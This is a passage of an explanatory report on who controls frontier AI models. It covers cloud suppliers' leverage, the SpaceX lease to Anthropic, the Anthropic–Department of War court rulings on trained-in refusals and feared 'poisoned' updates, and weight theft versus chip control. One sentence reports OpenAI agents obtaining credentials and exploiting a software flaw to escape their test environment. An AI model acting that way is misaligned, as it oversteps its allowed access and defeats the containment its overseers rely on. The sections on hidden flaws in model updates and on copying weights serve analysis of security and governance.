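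The suppliers have good reasons not to do this. All three own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing capacity and earn fees from selling Claude. Amazon and Google also influence Anthropic through financing. Zinner reports that Amazon has offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion instalments that depend on how much computing capacity the companies bring into service. Google has offered up to $20 billion through 2030 and can defer the part that depends on Anthropic's revenue.

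But Amazon's and Google's investments don't give them control of Anthropic. Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% of its shares and Google to 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own limit. Business partners mainly hold a class of stock that generally carries no votes, according to the company's prospectus. The founders will have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote after the stock market listing, and a separate trust can choose most of the directors. Amazon could therefore turn off many of the machines Anthropic uses, but it couldn't vote to replace Anthropic's chief executive.

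Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is different because Microsoft has rights to the models as well as the machines. When the two companies revised their agreement in October 2025, they announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing capacity. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft's customers needn't worry even if OpenAI disappeared, because Microsoft had the rights and the ability to continue the work.

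An ordinary datacenter operator that kept running a customer's model after a dispute would probably be misusing a trade secret. Microsoft might have a licence to do so, depending on its contract. A developer that grants its host such a licence gives up much of the protection that ownership would otherwise provide.

Oracle supplies OpenAI with computing capacity through Stargate, OpenAI's datacenter programme, but doesn't necessarily own the buildings. At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe developed the datacenter and Oracle leased it to provide computing to OpenAI. A dispute between Crusoe and Oracle could therefore affect OpenAI even if OpenAI had paid all its bills. According to AIStockWire, nobody has disclosed whether the parties can cancel $688 billion of OpenAI contracts, including those with Oracle and Microsoft.

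### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

SpaceX kept a right to take its computing capacity back from Anthropic, but the companies later agreed to postpone the date when either could use that right. The deal changed several times in 2026, so press accounts of it differ.

Anthropic announced on May 6 that it would use all the capacity at COLOSSUS I, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips (Axios, *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, 2026). Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed that the agreement would run through May 2029, with a 90-day exit clause.

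Many people took SpaceX's Colossus lease to Anthropic to be a three-year commitment. In late May, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said it was a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he said SpaceX had asked for the short term. He also said it would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", but might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce. The Standard noted in *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* that SpaceX's filing hadn't mentioned a six-month lease.

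The two descriptions may be compatible. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the companies' filings and found that SpaceX's final prospectus, dated June 12, allowed either company to give 90 days' notice after an initial three months. Together those periods last about 180 days, so on that reading SpaceX could have had the machines back by early November.

SpaceX also told the US securities regulator on June 1 that if the deal ended, it could easily give the capacity to other customers "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity". SpaceX was explaining why it didn't need to file the full agreements, so it had an interest in presenting Anthropic as replaceable. But the argument is plausible, and the same shortage would make it hard for Anthropic to find computing capacity elsewhere.

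Anthropic disclosed in October that, under the amended terms, it would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December. Either company can give notice to end one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March. Based on those dates, Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May 2027.

This makes an abrupt withdrawal less likely in the near future, if SpaceX honours the contract. Later, SpaceX could give notice simply because it wanted the chips to train Grok, its own model. It told the regulator in June that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences".

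But SpaceX would lose a lot of money by leaving. One customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. SpaceX didn't name the customer, but Bloomberg reported that it was Anthropic.

### When cloud companies cut off customers

Cloud companies have sometimes shut off a service without a court order. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks shortly after the site began releasing leaked US diplomatic cables. Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had asked Amazon about the site, but Amazon denied that a government inquiry was the reason. It said WikiLeaks had broken Amazon's terms of service by publishing material that it had no rights to and that could endanger people. WikiLeaks soon moved back to a host in Sweden.

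Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, found it harder to move to another host. On January 9, 2021, three days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend its account just before midnight the next day. AWS had sent Parler 98 posts that it said encouraged violence, and doubted that Parler could moderate such content. AWS cut off all of the site's hosting but offered to preserve its data and help Parler move it.

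Parler sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. AWS pointed to other terms that let it suspend or terminate a customer immediately. On January 21, Barbara Rothstein, a federal judge in Seattle, refused to order AWS to restore the service. She noted that Parler hadn't denied breaking the rules. The ruling was preliminary, but by then Parler had been offline for ten days.

Parler's chief executive, John Matze, had said the company was ready for such an event because it didn't depend on Amazon's proprietary technology. But it still needed another company to host it. Other suppliers refused to work with it, and Parler didn't return until February 15, about five weeks after the suspension.

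Microsoft acted more narrowly against an Israeli military unit in 2025. On August 6, the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, had stored huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, partly in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened an investigation, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

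Smith said that Microsoft hadn't looked at the customer's content during the investigation. It used its own business records, such as documents, emails and accounts, and found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. Confidential computing therefore wouldn't have stopped Microsoft, because an operator can decide that a customer is breaking its rules, and cut it off, without being able to read the customer's data.

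The unit had seven weeks between the report and Microsoft's announcement to move the data. The Guardian reported that the unit had transferred it out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and, according to sources, planned to use AWS. The surveillance may therefore have continued after Microsoft ended its involvement.

A cloud company can also take its concerns to the government instead of acting alone, as Amazon reportedly did when it warned US officials about Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

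A large AI developer would face a different problem from Parler's. Plenty of companies would like its business, and it can copy its weights to another datacenter fairly quickly, but it needs an enormous number of available chips. SpaceX's June prospectus described about 325,000 Nvidia chips for Anthropic alone. Chips available at short notice are also expensive. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that this cost significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. The expense helped turn a second-quarter operating profit into a $567 million loss.

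Anthropic has reduced the risk by using several suppliers and types of chip, which it says it manages as a "single, fungible pool". If one supplier left, Anthropic could shift some of the work to the others. When it announced the SpaceX deal in May, it also relaxed usage limits that its customers had complained about. Losing that capacity might bring back the limits without taking Claude offline. A developer that kept all its machines with one operator would have no other supplier to shift work to.

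## What a developer still controls after handing a model over: Claude on US military networks

When a developer delivers a model to a customer's own network, it may never see or touch that copy again, but the copy still behaves as the developer trained it to. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) fought in two courts over how much control a developer keeps after such a delivery. Anthropic won in one and lost in the other.

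### From the usage limits to the lawsuits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the defence department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The relationship was good at first, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

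Anthropic's usage policy for the military had fewer restrictions than its commercial one. It allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a human decision.

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

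Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from certain government systems. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company serve on the department's terms.

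Amodei refused on February 26 in a public letter, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the department makes military decisions, rather than private companies. But he argued that the law on surveillance hadn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough to run them. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

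On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces.

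Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under Section 3252, a military procurement provision that Congress wrote in 2010, and Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On March 5, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9. It filed in separate courts because challenges under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and the two February directives on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of court cases, the judges didn't want to spare one company a financial loss by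 managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

### What Anthropic could reach

The government's case began with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if Anthropic thought someone had crossed one of its red lines.

Claude on military networks works differently from a service that the developer runs itself, such as Claude Platform on AWS, where that worry would be reasonable. Two Anthropic executives described the military arrangement in declarations to the court, and Lin found that the government had no evidence to contradict them.

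Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it gives the model to the department or the department's main contractor. The deployed model doesn't learn from use or change on its own. Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

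Anthropic also can't send a small update and has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the department test the new model before approving it, giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests, and the department decides when to install the new version.

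This makes the usage policy a purely contractual limit. If an intelligence officer used Claude to track Americans in bulk, Anthropic couldn't see it or stop it. It would have to learn about the breach from someone else, and could then only sue or refuse to supply more models. It couldn't ban the officer the way OpenAI banned the maker of the Dean Phillips chatbot.

The government changed its argument as this became clear. In a declaration dated March 17, Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. By the final arguments in Lin's court, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now worried that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, with hidden flaws or with Anthropic's own moral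 and policy judgments secretly built in.

Lin answered that the department tests every version and decides when to install it. The government hadn't shown that the tests were inadequate, and it didn't claim that its audit of the existing models had found anything malicious. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, one whose inner workings people can't readily inspect.

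Her answer on testing depends on the government's failure to offer evidence, so it doesn't establish that tests would catch a carefully hidden flaw. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts a model might receive. But the same problem applies to every supplier the department might choose instead, so it is a weak reason to single out Anthropic.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law about covert attacks and reasoned that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term, even stubbornly, is not a saboteur.

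She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memo complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had never recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it himself.

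The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause in private. Its lawyers argued that the department wouldn't have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if the dispute were about speech. Lin thought the negotiations counted against the government, because officials wouldn't seek to work with a company they believed might sabotage them. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

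The government didn't defend the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to an order cancelling the Section 3252 designation and stopping agencies from carrying out the February directives. But her ruling doesn't oblige the department to use Claude. She wrote that the department is free to choose its AI suppliers and to end its contracts by lawful means.

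### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), discusses how Anthropic trains Claude much more than whether the company can reach a deployed copy.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks outright, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document of general principles that include avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Unlike a usage policy, these restrictions are contained in the model's weights, so they take effect even when Anthropic doesn't know that anyone has made a request.

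The majority concluded that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. It gave three reasons: Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into the model, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a recent disagreement over a military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

Lin had considered two similar incidents and found them much less troubling. In the first, Claude refused some prompts in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software supplier. The department's records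 don't show what worried the executive. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

Still, the department had some reason to worry about delay. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin described this as an offer to be flexible. But an officer in the middle of an operation might see having to phone a company for permission as much like a veto.

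The majority's point about trained-in restrictions is stronger than its point about the operation. The contract had no technical effect on Claude, so a disagreement over it couldn't by itself make the model refuse an order, but training could. A model trained to protect privacy might refuse some surveillance tasks even after Anthropic had signed an "all lawful uses" clause. The government made a similar argument in Lin's court, saying the risk existed regardless of the department's contractual rights. Lin counted this against the government, because it meant that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the designation by accepting the clause.

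The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this requires bad intent. The majority disagreed and focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it to deny its use, however good the developer's reasons.

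Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing from the Act's wording and history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who deliberately subvert a system through deception. In her view, the majority's definition would make any contractor a risk if it was willing and able to enforce contract terms the department considered too restrictive.

CCIA makes the related objection that the ruling treats open licensing terms like hostile acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. The definition seems very broad, since other AI developers also train their models to refuse some requests. An official would still have to find that excluding a particular supplier was necessary to protect national security, but the majority said judges owe "more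 deference" to the department on such assessments.

The best argument for the ruling is that the supplier's intent doesn't change the effect on a soldier. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold critical technology, alter it or set conditions on it can endanger an operation without intending sabotage. That is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but less clearly a reason to use a law about sabotage, since the department could have ended the contract and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier.

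### Why the courts could disagree

The two rulings don't directly contradict each other on the statutes, because the laws are worded differently and the judges reviewed different government actions.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713, from the 2018 Act |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest kind of act covered | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
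| Actions under review | The designation, the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Excluding Claude from the department's supply chain |
| Main fact about control | Anthropic can't reach a deployed model | Anthropic trains restrictions into the model |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all claims | The department won, 2–1 |

The word "adversary" gave Lin a reason to require hostility. The 2018 Act gives no such reason, so a judge could agree with both readings. The wider orders also made Anthropic's free speech claim easier to prove in her court, because the actions she was reviewing included posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics.

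The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin ruled that the government should have warned Anthropic before designating it, because the company could have corrected the mistake about remote access. She saw no emergency that justified skipping the warning. The 2018 Act lets an agency delay notice if it finds an urgent national security need, and the D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the department had told Anthropic promptly and let it respond afterwards. The department reviewed the designation and reaffirmed it on June 3 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

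The courts also disagreed about the department's motives, which the wording of the laws can't explain. Lin concluded that the department was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it was responding to the company's refusal to accept an essential contract term.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit were also considering different kinds of control. Lin was addressing a claim about remote access, on which the evidence was one-sided, while the D.C. Circuit was mainly concerned with behaviour that Anthropic had fixed in advance. A truck manufacturer that installs a speed limiter controls the truck's top speed for years without a radio link, and proving that no link exists wouldn't satisfy a buyer who needs to drive faster.

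The comparison with a speed limiter is imperfect because training is much less precise, and models can act in ways their developers didn't intend. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a sensible concern about using any AI model in war, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is in control, because an unpredictable model is partly outside its developer's control too.

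Both disputes may continue. The government appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

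### Who held which power

The department and its contractors could use the deployed model, and Anthropic couldn't monitor how they used it. They could also stop the model, as could any cloud provider that ran it for them. Anthropic could only stop supplying new versions. Withholding them wouldn't affect an operation already under way, but it would matter more over time as the deployed model fell behind newer ones.

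Anthropic kept the original weights and could copy them freely. The department or its contractors had custody of the delivered copy, though its weights were not necessarily readable.

Anthropic alone decided how each version of the model would behave on delivery, but only the department could replace the old version with it. Either could therefore block a new version, and each needed the other's cooperation to get the one it wanted. In principle, the department might try to retrain a delivered copy to remove its restrictions, but it would need access to the weights and people with the skill to do it, and Anthropic would probably object that this broke their agreement.

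The department controlled who could use Claude on its networks. Anthropic tried to prevent certain uses with two bans, but these depended on the department keeping its word. The government, however, could cut Anthropic off from customers. Before Lin's injunction in March, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

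For now, the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. But the department can escape Anthropic's restrictions this way only by giving up the model. If it wanted a Claude that would carry out every lawful order, it would still need Anthropic to train one, or the means to retrain a copy itself.

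## Weights and chips compared as means of control

Anyone who wants to run a model without its developer's help needs a copy of the weights and enough chips. A developer or government that wants to prevent this can guard the weights, restrict access to chips, or both.

| | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Takes minutes and costs almost nothing | Requires the design and a factory that very few companies can build |
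| Detection | A stolen copy looks like any other large file | A big cluster needs a building and many megawatts, but a single chip is easy to hide |
| Keeping others out | Depends on secrecy, which one leak can end | Manufacturers, exporters and operators can refuse to supply them, though smugglers get some through |
| Obsolescence | A leading model can lose its lead within months | Chips fall behind newer generations over several years |

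### Copying Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is a convenient example because anyone can download it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced the model in July 2026 and published its weights later that month. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights.

Moonshot stores most of the weights in four bits, or half a byte, each. The published files come to 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026). A line carrying 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary equipment in a datacenter, would transfer them in about 21 minutes. If each weight took up one byte, the file would be 2.8 terabytes and the transfer would take about 37 minutes.

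A developer can use the same arithmetic for defence. If it limited the data leaving a group of secure machines to 10 megabits a second, copying K3 from them would take about two weeks, which gives security staff time to detect the theft. Customers might not notice the limit, since the answers are mostly text, which takes up little space. But the limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

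### From a file to a working service

The chips have to hold the model's weights in their own fast memory for it to respond at a useful speed. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights to produce each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, but the selection changes from token to token, so all of them have to be loaded.

Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six could hold the 1.56-terabyte file and ten could hold a version with one byte per weight. The practical minimum is higher because the chips also need memory for the conversations in progress. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that K3 barely fits on a machine with eight B300s and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more chips for efficiency.

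Eight chips are not very expensive to rent. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) lists prices from $2.26 to $3.00 per chip per hour, or $158,000 to $210,000 a year for one copy.

Serving millions of people would take thousands of chips. If a service has five million users and 2% of them have a request running at the busiest moment, it must handle 100,000 sessions at once. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports 48 simultaneous sessions on eight GB300 chips, or six per chip, in a test that replayed real coding sessions. At that rate, the service would need about 16,700 chips, holding more than 2,000 copies of the model. Renting them at B300 prices would cost between $330 million and $440 million a year. With the same power per chip as SpaceX's COLOSSUS I, they would use about 23 megawatts.

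This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. Ordinary chat would need fewer chips than coding agents, which keep long histories in memory. But the eight chips in the LMSYS test produced only 541 tokens a second in total, about 11 per session, which many users would find slow. CoreWeave, a cloud company, tested K3 with at most 32 simultaneous users on 16 chips. At that ratio, two users per chip, the total would rise to 50,000 chips.

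Moonshot's experience shows that weights are of little use without enough chips to run them. The company had the weights, the engineers who trained them and every right to use them. But Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new retail subscribers three days after the launch because demand was close to the limit of its computing clusters.

A service also needs software that suits the model. K3's design differs so much from those of earlier models that LMSYS had to rebuild much of its serving program, with help from Moonshot and Nvidia. Fifteen rounds of improvements raised the speed for a single user from 44 to 113 tokens a second. One early version used a slightly incorrect formula, so the model's internal state drifted while its answers still looked right. A thief who took a closed model's weights without its serving software would have to find such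 errors without the developer's help.

But a thief may not want to serve millions of people. An intelligence agency that wanted a private model for hacking could spend around $20 million a year to run 100 copies on 800 chips, enough for 4,800 sessions by the LMSYS figure. A shortage of chips limits how widely someone can use stolen weights much more than whether they can use them at all.

### Guarding the file

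*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers a developer could probably stop at each. Anthropic and Google DeepMind later referred to RAND's work in their safety policies.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
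| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

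Developers describe their defences in similar terms. When Anthropic adopted stronger protections in May 2025, it said they should stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but it excluded insiders with extensive access and state programmes that specifically targeted the company. This roughly matches RAND's third level, without its hardest insider cases. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement and gave level 5 security as an example of a protection that one company might be unable to achieve alone. Outsiders can rarely check companies' descriptions of their own security.

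An attacker can steal weights in mostly the same ways as any other valuable file. An attacker might steal an employee's credentials, bribe or threaten someone with access, find a flaw in the software, or tamper with the hardware. Each additional datacenter and partner adds people and machines that the developer has to trust. Anthropic's use of several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to shut Claude down, but it also gives a thief more places to steal the weights from.

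The model itself can also be a security problem. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials and found a previously unknown software flaw when they escaped their test environment in July. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, blame the people who disabled the safeguards and built the environment, and object to describing the models as having "gone rogue". Either way, a developer has to protect its systems from the inside as well as the outside.

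### Distillation and open weights

Distillation, the training of a new model on another model's answers, gets around the security protecting the weights. The new model is an imitation, and training it takes computing power, but the imitator needs only the access an ordinary customer has.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation relies on Anthropic's own analysis of its traffic, and the number of exchanges isn't a measure of how much they improved the Chinese models. K3's unusual internal design is unlikely to have come from Claude's answers. A developer can block suspicious accounts and limit each customer's queries, but someone who copies a model carefully can be hard to distinguish from a busy business customer.

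American companies also learn from Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the first data for refining its own model, Inkling. Thinking Machines didn't have to bypass any security, because Kimi was already open.

A developer that publishes its weights can't recall them, and users can often remove the model's safeguards with little computing power (Ball 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). Developers that keep their weights secret also gain less from exclusive control when a public model can do nearly the same work.

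The best open model was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with further training. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

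Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average delay at four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, put it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The difference suggests that public tests overstate how well open models perform, perhaps because developers can train for them. Raschka also points out that developers of closed models may have had stronger private models earlier, which would make the true gap longer.

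The gap can be much larger for dangerous abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government assessment of K3's hacking skills in July 2026. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in a browser component. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't have got the same results from those models. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

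Secrecy therefore protects a lead for a limited time. If the three-month estimate is right, then by December, free public models would nearly match a leading model stolen in September. But those months could matter a great deal if the thief could use the model to find serious security flaws before anyone fixed them.

K3's licence still gives Moonshot some control over the model. According to the newsletter Interconnected, a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell K3 as a cloud service. CoreWeave tells its customers to bring their own licence. Such terms work best against companies that own large datacenters, because they are easy to find and have a lot to lose in court. The terms do little to constrain a small group running K3 privately.

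Open release also helps Moonshot work around its shortage of chips. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that other companies can run the model on their own machines, so Moonshot benefits from computing power it doesn't have.

### Who has the chips

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips can't be copied like files, few companies supply them, regulators can count them, and large datacenters are hard to hide. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns.

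The world's AI chips now have about as much computing power as 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip from 2022, according to Epoch AI. It tentatively estimates that OpenAI used at least about a tenth of the total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX have access to more computing power than any other developers, although it says it knows the American industry best. The developer figures cover all the chips each company uses, including rented ones, so they don't show who could switch the chips off.

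Ownership is also concentrated by country. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, but the two are far from equal. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's COLOSSUS II, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, not the two countries' total computing power.

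There are still far too many chips for anyone to control every use of them. At the end of 2025, the world had about 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, according to Epoch AI. The imagined service with five million users would need about 0.5% of them.

Chips also keep their value longer than a model keeps its lead. SemiAnalysis reports in *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* that a GB300 processes about 76% more tokens per second on K3 than the previous-generation GB200. An owner of GB200s is at a disadvantage but can still run K3 and whatever open model replaces it.

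Better software gradually reduces how many chips a given ability requires. Ball expects any expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If that held for K3's abilities, the service that needed 16,700 chips would need about 1,700 a year later. So restricting chips is better for delaying a rival's access to an ability than for preventing it permanently, and it works best on the newest and most demanding models.

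### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has used its position in the chip industry to restrict China. A company needs a US licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they apply to TSMC.

The limits have changed several times. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, but agreed that summer to allow the sales again. In December, Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, but would still exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

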